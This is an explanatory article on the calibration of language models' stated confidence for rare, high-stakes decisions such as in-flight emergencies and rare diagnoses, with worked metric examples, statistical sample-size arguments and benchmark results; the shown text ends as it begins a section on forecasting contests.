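# Can the confidence a language model states be trusted in rare, high-stakes situations?

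## What a stated confidence is and how it is checked

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text plausibly. Users can ask an assistant built on such a model how likely its answer is to be right, and the reply will contain a number or a phrase, such as "95% sure" or "almost certain". Researchers call this the model's stated confidence, or verbalised confidence. Whether anyone should act on it depends on how often answers given with that confidence turn out to be right. People can measure this only if they have many such answers and can later find out which were right.

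An airliner might lose part of its hydraulics and, a few minutes later, start to show airspeed readings that disagree. The crew has a checklist for each failure, but the two conflict at one step, and no checklist covers both failures together. The crew describes the situation to a language model, which returns a course of action with the words "95% sure". Similarly, a clinician might ask the model about a patient who has the signs of a common infection, except for one blood result that fits a disease most doctors see once in a career. The model's diagnosis is the rare disease, also with "95% sure".

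### Where a confidence can come from

The model generates the 95% word by word, as it does the answer, and nothing in that process forces the number to match how often the model is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do". That may well be true, but the model's stated confidence can still match how often it is right. The only way to find out is to count how many of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct, and do the same for other confidence levels.

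A model can be asked to state its confidence as a number or as a phrase. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) requested the number together with the answer in some prompts and in a second turn in others. They also let models pick from a fixed list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". A phrase has to be converted to a number before it can be scored, and they did this in two ways, using a survey of what 123 people took the phrases to mean and using the share of right answers that went with each phrase on a separate set of questions. The survey method has a weakness, because such phrases have no fixed meaning. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher likelihood when the event is more common and, among equally common events, when the consequences are more severe. These two effects work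 against each other when a failure is both rare and severe.

Three other signals do not depend on what the model writes about itself:

- Before each token (a word or part of a word) the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The token probability of an answer is the probability that this distribution gives to the answer's own words. Many commercial models do not expose it.
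- A user can put the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and take the share of replies that agree. This measures output consistency, and a model can of course repeat the same mistake ten times.
- Researchers with access to the network's internal state can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from that state whether the answer will be right.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate model that learns to predict another model's errors. Studies often treat such confidence signals as interchangeable, which *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) criticises. The signals are different quantities with different failings, but each gives a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, so the same measures can score them all.

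### Twenty answers scored by hand

In an invented example, a model answers twenty questions and states its confidence in each answer. Someone later finds out which answers were right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The 60% in the bottom row is the base rate, the share of all answers that are right. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In a perfectly calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds for every other confidence level. This model is overconfident at every level, most of all at the lowest.

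The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the mismatch in one number. Researchers who study language models usually use the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The ECE is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign and weighting each group by its number of answers. Here the gaps are 10, 20 and 40 percentage points, and the groups hold a half, a quarter and a quarter of the answers, so the ECE is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 points, or 0.20. Real confidences take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins (90–100%, 80–90% and so on). The choice of bins affects the result because overconfident and underconfident answers within one bin cancel out. Tian and colleagues square the gaps, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

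The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90%, a right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the ten answers at 90%, eight right and two wrong, add 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70. The answers at 80% add 1.40 and those at 60% add 1.60, for a total of 4.70. Dividing by the twenty answers gives a score of 0.235. Lower is better. A perfect score is zero, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25 whether its answers are right or wrong. The Brier score is also *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*).

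*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The twelve right and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. Each of the eight right answers at 90% has higher confidence than six wrong answers and ties with two, so it scores 7 points, for a total of 56. The three right answers at 80% score 5 points each, and the one at 60% scores 2. The sum is 73, so the AUROC is 73/96, or about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would be the same if the model had stated 9%, 8% and 6% instead, even though its calibration would be very different.

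Discrimination makes *selective prediction* possible, which means acting on the model's answer only when its confidence passes a threshold and sending the other cases to a person. With a 90% threshold, the system answers ten of the twenty questions (a *coverage* of 50%) and gets eight right. If it answered all twenty, it would get twelve right.

### A perfectly calibrated model that is no help

If every confidence in the table were replaced with 60%, the model's average accuracy, and the answers stayed the same, the ECE would be exactly zero. All the answers would fall into one group with a stated confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%. But the AUROC would fall to 0.5, because every right answer would tie with every wrong one. Any threshold would accept either all the answers or none, so a crew that read "60% sure" on every reply couldn't use the confidence to tell which replies were more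 likely to be right.

The second model's Brier score of 0.24 is almost the same as the first model's 0.235, although the two models have opposite faults. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the score that reveals these faults. If a share *q* of the answers with stated confidence *p* is right, their average squared error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which can be rearranged into (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation step by step.

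The first part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaged over the groups by size it gives the term with the name *reliability*, which, rather confusingly, is better when lower. In the example it is ½ × 0.01 + ¼ × 0.04 + ¼ × 0.16 = 0.055. The second part would remain even if every stated number were correct, because each group still mixes right answers with wrong ones. Its average here is 0.18, and it splits again. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times its complement, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and depends only on how many answers were right. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the base rate: ½ × 0.2² + ¼ × 0² + ¼ × 0.4² = 0.06. So

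Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.055 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.235.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out that the three terms no longer add up exactly if the confidences within a bin differ. It also interprets reliability more intuitively, as the improvement one would get by replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. In the last column below, this replacement changes 90%, 80% and 60% to 80%, 60% and 20%.

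| | As stated | Always 60% | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Reliability | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.180 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful if its Brier score is lower than its uncertainty term, which means that resolution must exceed reliability. The original model barely passes this test. Its confidences carry information, but extracting it requires a record of the model's past answers. No correction can help the model that always states 60%, because its confidences carry no information. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence is worth having.

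Even a good AUROC can overstate how well an estimator judges answers. Xia and colleagues describe an estimator that responds only to the difficulty of the question and ignores the answer, yet can do well on both calibration and discrimination. A crew that got two contradictory answers to the same question from such a system would see the same confidence on both.

### Which class does the present case belong to?

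All of these measures describe groups of answers, not individual ones. In the corrected column, "80%" means that eight of ten answers were right. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) includes a sample prompt in which the answer 51 to "What is 7 less than 58?" has a stated confidence of 44%. The answer is correct, but one correct answer neither confirms nor refutes the 44%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) quotes the documentation of one commercial decision model, in which the vendor concedes that its rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer".

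Any single answer belongs to many groups, and the rate of the outcome can differ between them. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) shows this with invented risk scores of the sort that algorithms assign to people. Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and her score is 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. Among people with that score, the rate is 80% for white people and for 20-year-olds, 67.5% for women, and 70% for white women aged 20. All of these figures are correct, and the score is calibrated by race and by age, but it is unclear which figure is Emily's probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. It is also familiar in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) notes that valid methods can give one patient very different risks.

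Only a predictor that never errs could be calibrated in every class of cases because, as Hu observes, the errors of any imperfect predictor form a class of their own. In the worked example, the two wrong answers given at 90% confidence form such a class, with an accuracy of zero. Someone therefore has to decide which classes matter.

The natural choice is the narrowest class that fits the case. *On Individual Risk* (2014) applies this idea to the chance that a man called Sam will die within a year. Sam can be compared with people of his age and sex, then with those who also smoke and drink as he does. Each added detail makes the comparison more apt but the group smaller, until only Sam is left. The airline crew's case narrows in the same way, from all questions put to the model, to questions about flying, to emergencies, to double failures, to this pair of failures on this type of aircraft.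 That last class may have no earlier member, and the narrowest class for the clinician's case has perhaps one.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the sets one cares about. *On Individual Risk* is more guarded. It argues that forecasts that have passed a suitable battery of tests against outcomes deserve some limited confidence in the single case, and that it can be sensible to deliberately ignore details to keep a class large enough to test. This seems right for common conditions. A hospital that sees hundreds of pneumonias a year can check a model on those cases and need not worry about the problem. But this reasoning assumes that the set of interest contains past cases. To find a class with enough of them, a crew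 would have to ignore the details that make its situation an emergency.

Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration on rare cases. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at "95% sure" and 950 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that value. If ten of those answers concerned rare cases and only four of the ten were right, the other 990 include 946 right answers, or 95.6%. Leaving out the rare cases would therefore change the overall figure by only about half a percentage point, too little to notice. Yet a clinician with a rare case would be relying on a model that had been right 40% of the time in such cases, though ten cases are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Rare cases are also liable to involve *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases on which a model was trained or checked and those it is now given. To take the 95% at face value, the crew or the clinician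 has to rely on the model's record on other, more common questions, and needs some reason to believe that it errs about as often on this one.

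## Statistical theory: how many cases a check needs

Suppose a hospital finds five past patients with the rare disease, puts their cases to the model and gets five correct diagnoses. A model that is wrong on 45% of such cases would still produce that record about once in twenty tries. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.45, so the five diagnoses show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below 45%. (This 95% describes the statistical method and has nothing to do with the confidence the model states.)

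The same equation gives the number of cases needed for a stricter claim. To show an error rate below 1%, the hospital needs 0.99ⁿ to fall below 0.05, which first happens at *n* = 299. If one answer is wrong, the requirement rises to 473. For records without errors, the *rule of three* puts the highest error rate still possible at approximately 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when the error rate *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. For 30 right answers the rule gives 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%. For five it gives 60%, well above the exact figure of 45%, because *p* is no longer small.

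Showing that a model's stated confidence is wrong takes fewer cases than confirming that it is accurate. In the previous section, a model was right on four of ten rare cases in which it had said "95% sure". If its accuracy on such cases were really 95%, it would get four or fewer right about three times in a million, so ten cases are enough to reject the 95%. But its true accuracy could still be between about 12% and 74%.

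### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over thirty years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so one copy would need over a million years to show a single failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years.

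Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to trust a repaired program is to run it again for a long time without failure. Language models that are replaced every few months have the same problem, since strictly speaking the track record belongs to the old model.

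Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. A language model that a crew consults in emergencies is such a system, because testers can ask it thousands of questions between emergencies. But testers must also decide whether each answer was right, and for a double failure that may take a panel of pilots much longer than running the test.

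A crew also needs a much weaker assurance than one failure in a billion hours. It might only need to know that when a model says it is 95% sure, it isn't right just 60% of the time. Twenty suitable cases would settle that fairly well. A model with 95% accuracy gets 17 or more of them right 98% of the time, and a model with 60% accuracy does so less than 2% of the time. This test is easy to run for common questions, but nobody has twenty cases of the crew's particular pair of failures.

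Asking several models and multiplying their chances of error can make up for missing cases only if the models err independently. Engineers tried the same approach with software by having separate teams write versions of one program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show how much independence matters. With one run per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions are independent, and could be as high as one in 100 if they aren't. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so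 when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. An unusual emergency is presumably a hard input for every model the crew could ask, so agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently.

### What earlier experience can add

Crews and clinicians rarely start with no prior knowledge, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to work out what prior belief can contribute. An observer describes the possible failure rates with a probability distribution and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give a 50% chance of surviving another thousand, and a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion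 hours of testing without failure. The observer can claim more only by starting with a stronger belief in the program's reliability, and to conclude after a thousand-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed that before the test.

That belief could come from similar products. If all *n* earlier products met their targets, and the observer knew nothing beforehand about their success rate, the next one has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting its target, or 6/7 after five successes. Littlewood and Strigini note that this reasoning can fail because the earlier products may be an unrepresentative sample of their kind, or the new product may be of a different kind. They add that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are.

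Statisticians call the use of related cases *borrowing strength*. In the 1,000 answers from the previous section, the model was right on 946 of 990 common cases and four of ten rare ones. Its estimated accuracy on rare cases depends on how much weight the common cases get. The estimate is 95% (950/1,000) if each common case counts as much as a rare one, about 68% if all 990 together count as much as ten rare cases, and 40% if they count for nothing. With so few rare cases, the data do not determine the right weight, so someone has to judge how far competence on common cases carries over to rare ones. Experiments on unfamiliar subjects, described in a later section, bear on that judgement.

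### Detecting miscalibration and measuring it

A full check of calibration takes more cases than a check of a single error rate, because it has to compare confidence with accuracy at every level of confidence. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) offers a formula for how many. Several of the paper's proofs have faults, and its only author lists no institution, so it needs a close look despite its confident abstract.

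Wang calls the difference between accuracy and confidence at a given confidence level the calibration gap, so the ECE is the average size of this gap. The formula needs a limit, *L*, on how fast the gap can change as confidence changes. With *L* = 1, a model that is 3 points overconfident at 90% can be at most 8 points overconfident at 95%; with *L* = 2, the maximum is 13. Without such a limit, the gap could jump between neighbouring levels, and we could learn nothing about one level from answers at another.

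The formula follows from a compromise over bins. Let ε be the error rate and *m* the number of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. With *B* bins of equal width, averaging inside a bin can hide a gap of up to *L*/*B*, so narrow bins are better. But narrow bins hold few answers, and chance then shifts the accuracy measured in each by about √(ε*B*/*m*). The best choice makes the two errors equal, and the remaining error is

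(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3).

Wang calls this the verification floor. Halving it takes eight times as many answers, whereas in ordinary sampling four times as many would do.

Detecting that a model is miscalibrated takes fewer answers than measuring by how much. For example, a model might say "99% sure" every time and be right 98% of the time. The observed error rate fluctuates by about √(ε/*m*), so an excess of ε is detectable once the fluctuation is smaller than ε, which requires more than about 1/ε answers. By the formula, measuring the ECE to within ε requires *L*/ε² answers. For an error rate of 1% and *L* = 1, the numbers are as follows.

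| Aim | Marked answers needed |
|---|---|
| Show that the error rate is below 1%, if no errors occur | 299 |
| Notice an error rate of 2% where the model implies 1%: order of magnitude (1/ε) | 100 |
| The same, with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of success | about 900 |
| Measure the ECE to within 1 point (*L*/ε²) | 10,000 |

The distinction between noticing a gap and measuring it is sound in general, but the figure of 10,000 is doubtful. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and its confidences roughly match, most of them will fall between about 98% and 100%. With *L* = 1, the gap can change by only 2 points over that range, so one bin would do nearly as well as many, and a sample large enough to notice the gap would provide much of what is needed to measure it. Wang's proof that no method can do better assumes that the confidences spread over a window of fixed width centred on 99%, but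 that window can be at most 2 points wide because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

The floor is too high for small samples. With 100 answers it is 4.6 points, but if a model's confidence averages 99% and it is right 99% of the time, the ECE can't exceed 2 points in any sample, because confidence and accuracy each fall short of 100% by an average of 1 point.

The derivations also have problems. One drops a factor equal to the number of intervals. Another compares only miscalibrations that all have the same ECE, which cannot show that the ECE is hard to estimate. A third relies on the theory of recovering a signal from random noise, but *On Estimation of $L_r$-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models* (Han, Jiao and Mukherjee, 2017) had already given a method for that setting whose error is smaller by a logarithmic factor. This contradicts Wang's conjecture that the formula is exact. The factor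 is about 2.4 at 10,000 answers and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants. *L* is also hard to determine. For one model on one set of questions, Wang reports 5.00 in one table and 2.45 in another. The formula is best read as a rough guide to how the number of cases needed grows when confidences are spread widely, and the "floors" that Wang computes for published results shouldn't be taken as hard limits.

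Wang also proposes a test that needs fewer cases. Instead of marking a random sample, the tester picks questions at the confidence levels where the gap is still uncertain. Wang claims that this removes *L* from the formula, so that measuring the gap takes no more cases than noticing it. The proof assumes that the gap cannot stay near zero over a wide range of confidence. This doesn't follow from *L*, which limits only how fast the gap can change, and it is false for a perfectly calibrated model, whose gap is zero throughout. Wang's experiments give the claim some support. They tested three open models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. With 2,000 chosen questions, the error was between 0.8 and 0.9 points for all three models, although their estimated *L* ranged from 1.4 to 2.5. The method requires a stock of questions at every level of confidence and someone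 able to mark the answers, so it can't make up for missing cases.

### Checking without right answers

Marking answers is expensive, and for rare cases it may be impossible. Wang claims that a model's self-evaluation can't replace it, because without marked answers self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information about calibration". Wang compares two possible worlds in which the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but is perfectly calibrated in one and badly miscalibrated in the other. Someone who sees only the model's outputs can't tell these worlds apart, so their estimate of its calibration must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

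The proof as written adds a gap of up to 100 points to a confidence near 99%, which would make accuracy nearly 200%. This error is easy to fix by subtracting the gap instead, so that the answers given at 99% are all wrong. The corrected proof gives a worst-case result. It shows that no method works for every conceivable miscalibration, which is a much weaker claim than "zero information". If a model answers the same question ten times, gives ten incompatible answers and states 90% confidence each time, at most one answer can be right. The model is therefore overconfident by at least 80 points, and we can tell this without looking up the answer. If the ten answers agreed, that would prove nothing about whether the stated confidence was accurate.

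Wang's experiments don't support the stronger claim. They tested whether confidence correlates with the size of the calibration gap, and most of the results were not statistically significant. But the models gave between 77% and 92% of their MMLU answers more than 99% confidence, which left few bins to compare. Several of the reported correlations are −0.50 with a *p*-value of 0.67, which is what three bins would give. In the same experiments, confidence did predict whether answers were right.

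With a suitable assumption, a model's calibration can be improved without marked answers. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a second, weaker model is calibrated and use it to correct the stronger one. In their example, the strong model forecasts a 10% chance of an event in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model always forecasts 50%. If it is calibrated, the event must happen half the time, so the strong model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction under the Brier score raises them to 20% and 80%. This improves the score by 0.01 however the events are distributed between the two halves, provided the 50% is correct.

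Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this sort exists exactly when the two models' forecasts cannot both be calibrated. They tested the correction on three families of small open models (8 billion parameters each) with three multiple-choice question sets, using each model before its assistant training as the reference for the same model afterward. The correction reduced the ECE by over 40% on common benchmarks. They also show that a slightly miscalibrated reference can still help if the contradiction between the models is large enough to outweigh its errors. For rare emergencies, however, the original question remains, because someone has to know that the reference model is at least nearly calibrated on them, and two models that learned from similar text may well share the same mistake.

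### Cases that the sample lacks

For sufficiently rare cases, no useful guarantee can hold without assumptions about the model, so a guarantee cannot replace these judgements. Suppose one case in 10,000 involves a certain double failure, and the tester has a random sample of 1,000 cases. The chance that the sample contains no such failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Now compare two worlds, one where the model is always right about the double failure and one where it is always wrong, with everything else the same. About nine times out of ten, the tester sees data that fit both worlds equally well. Any method that then guarantees high accuracy on double failures would give the same guarantee in the world where the model is always wrong. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (Fotias, 2026) reports a related obstacle in the design of scientific experiments, where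 sample size becomes a problem if error rates have to be controlled in a rare tail of adverse conditions instead of on average.

*Conformal prediction*, a popular method that assumes very little, has the same limit. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The tester takes 999 past cases with known answers, scores how poorly the model rated the right answer in each, and finds the 950th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than that. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

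The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases. If the sets contain the right answer in 96% of common cases and never in a rare class that makes up 1% of the total, the overall rate is still 95%. The guarantee would hold even though a clinician with a patient from that class would always get a wrong set. The tester can repeat the procedure within the class, but this takes at least 19 past cases from that class for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including every possible answer. The tester also can't get a guarantee for one exact combination of symptoms and test results without assuming something about how similar cases behave, because the sample will almost never contain that combination. If the new case comes from a different source than the old ones, even the average guarantee no longer holds.

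Testers can also produce rare cases deliberately. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) do this for self-driving cars using *importance sampling*, which draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and reduces their weight in the result to compensate. If a situation makes up one real case in 10,000 but one test in ten, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. To estimate a failure rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value, random testing takes about 38,000 cases, or 198,000 by the more cautious formula in their paper. In their simulations, importance sampling needed 43 times fewer cases for a driving controller and over 600 times fewer for a program that recognises traffic signs.

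The weights are only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of how often each situation occurs. Arief and colleagues assume that this distribution is known and, in their main algorithm, that it is a normal distribution. If a double failure is really ten times as common as the tester thinks, its contribution to the estimated failure rate is ten times too small. A crew already in the emergency doesn't need this weight, because it wants to know how often the model is right in such emergencies, however rare they are. Testers could estimate this by writing 300 variants of the double failure and counting the model's correct answers. The variants would have to resemble real double failures in every respect that affects the model, including how a frightened crew would describe them.

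Someone would also have to know the right course of action in each variant. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini's review of their own argument, noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test itself more important. One such doubt is about the oracle, the engineers' term for whatever decides whether an output is correct. For a diagnosis, a later biopsy or the course of the disease can sometimes serve as the oracle. For two failures whose checklists contradict each other, it may be a group of experts who have never seen the situation either.

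## Question sets and forecasting contests

Exam and trivia questions have known answers, so testers can ask a model thousands of them and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* with eleven models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The paper's detailed tables give lower averages, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is nine points in both cases.

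The gap differs greatly between the six question sets. The percentages below are averages over the eleven models.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 86 | 84% | 59% |
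| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, true about half the time | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two sets that were easiest for them and overconfident on the other four. This is clearest in the logic puzzles, which were easy for some models and hard for others. OpenAI's o3 solved 97% of them and its older GPT-4o solved 36%, but GPT-4o was slightly more confident, averaging 86% to o3's 82%.

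The study kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut the number of logic puzzles from 230 to 86. It also left out 54 replies in which a model wrote something like "maybe" instead of an answer, though these might be the most useful replies in an emergency.

### Harder questions, more overconfidence

Question sets usually differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question describes an American by sex and an age already reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compute the actual chance from official US life tables. For each age in the range, they multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add up the results.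 Each guess is therefore scored with an exact probability, unaffected by luck.

The tables also show the best possible guess. A model that always gave that guess would be within the range 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, so their guesses were nearly as good as possible, but their confidence was often far off. At the hardest level, within one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the real chance of being within the range was 9.6%. At the easiest, within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real chance was 92.0%. From the hardest level to the easiest, the real chance rose by 82 points, but the stated confidence rose by only 46.

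Confidence followed the real chance much more closely in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than in the other six (average correlations of 0.94 and 0.48). The overconfidence of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, grew by one point for every point of added difficulty, which means that its confidence hardly responded to the range. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the increase was only 0.05 points. Some models may have remembered the life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the check found almost no such use in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose overconfidence still grew by only 0.18 points per point of difficulty.

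Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people, which they call the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right but can't tell which are which. If it always states 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. A model that can partly recognise difficulty will show a weaker form of the effect. The pattern can therefore arise without a general tendency towards overconfidence, although training on human approval may add one.

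This means that if rare cases are also harder than the cases used to check the model, the model would be overconfident on them even if the check found perfect calibration. Correcting its confidence based on common cases could make the overconfidence worse. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 83% confidence on the reading questions and got 99% right, so a tester who saw only those would raise its confidence. But on the logic puzzles, it stated 71% confidence and got 45% right.

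Rare cases can be easy. A disease that few doctors ever see may have a distinctive description in every textbook, and a model could find it easier than a common disease with vague symptoms. The model would also do better if it could recognise hard cases. This is easy in LifeEval because the question states the range, one year or 20, but a crew's description of two failures doesn't include a similar indication of difficulty.

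### Private questions and unknowable ones

Models may have seen the answers to public question sets during training. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, avoided this by using 200 new, private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions involve spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others ask for precise calculations, for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered each question three times. All three companies have since released newer models.

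Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. That comparison is harsh on the models, because a guesser who is usually wrong and states low confidence can get a good score more easily. The Brier score's uncertainty term is small when answers are nearly always wrong or nearly always right. A fairer comparison is each model's own uncertainty term, the score it would get by always stating its average accuracy. The last column below shows this term for the two best models and the five that did worse than guessing.

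| Model | Right | Brier score | Score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

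By this standard, the confidence stated by Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat useful, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no value, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was badly misleading. Nearly all of its stated confidences were close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated. Of the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence improved its score about twice as much as Gemini's did.

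On the unknowable questions, the strongest models stated about 25% confidence and were right more often than that. This caution may not carry over to emergencies. The prompt told the models that 25 means a random guess among the four options, and a question about a kiosk in Madrid is obviously one that a model can't answer from memory, whereas an emergency outside the model's knowledge may look just like one within it.

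ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a human Brier score of 0.105, nearly equal to the best models. It comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it says very little about how models compare with people in general.

### Forecasts of events that haven't happened

The strongest evidence for trusting stated probabilities comes from forecasting contests. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have memorised them, and the organisers score every forecast once the outcome is known. Many of the events are also one-offs, like a particular election or war, which makes the contests more relevant to unprecedented emergencies than trivia questions are.

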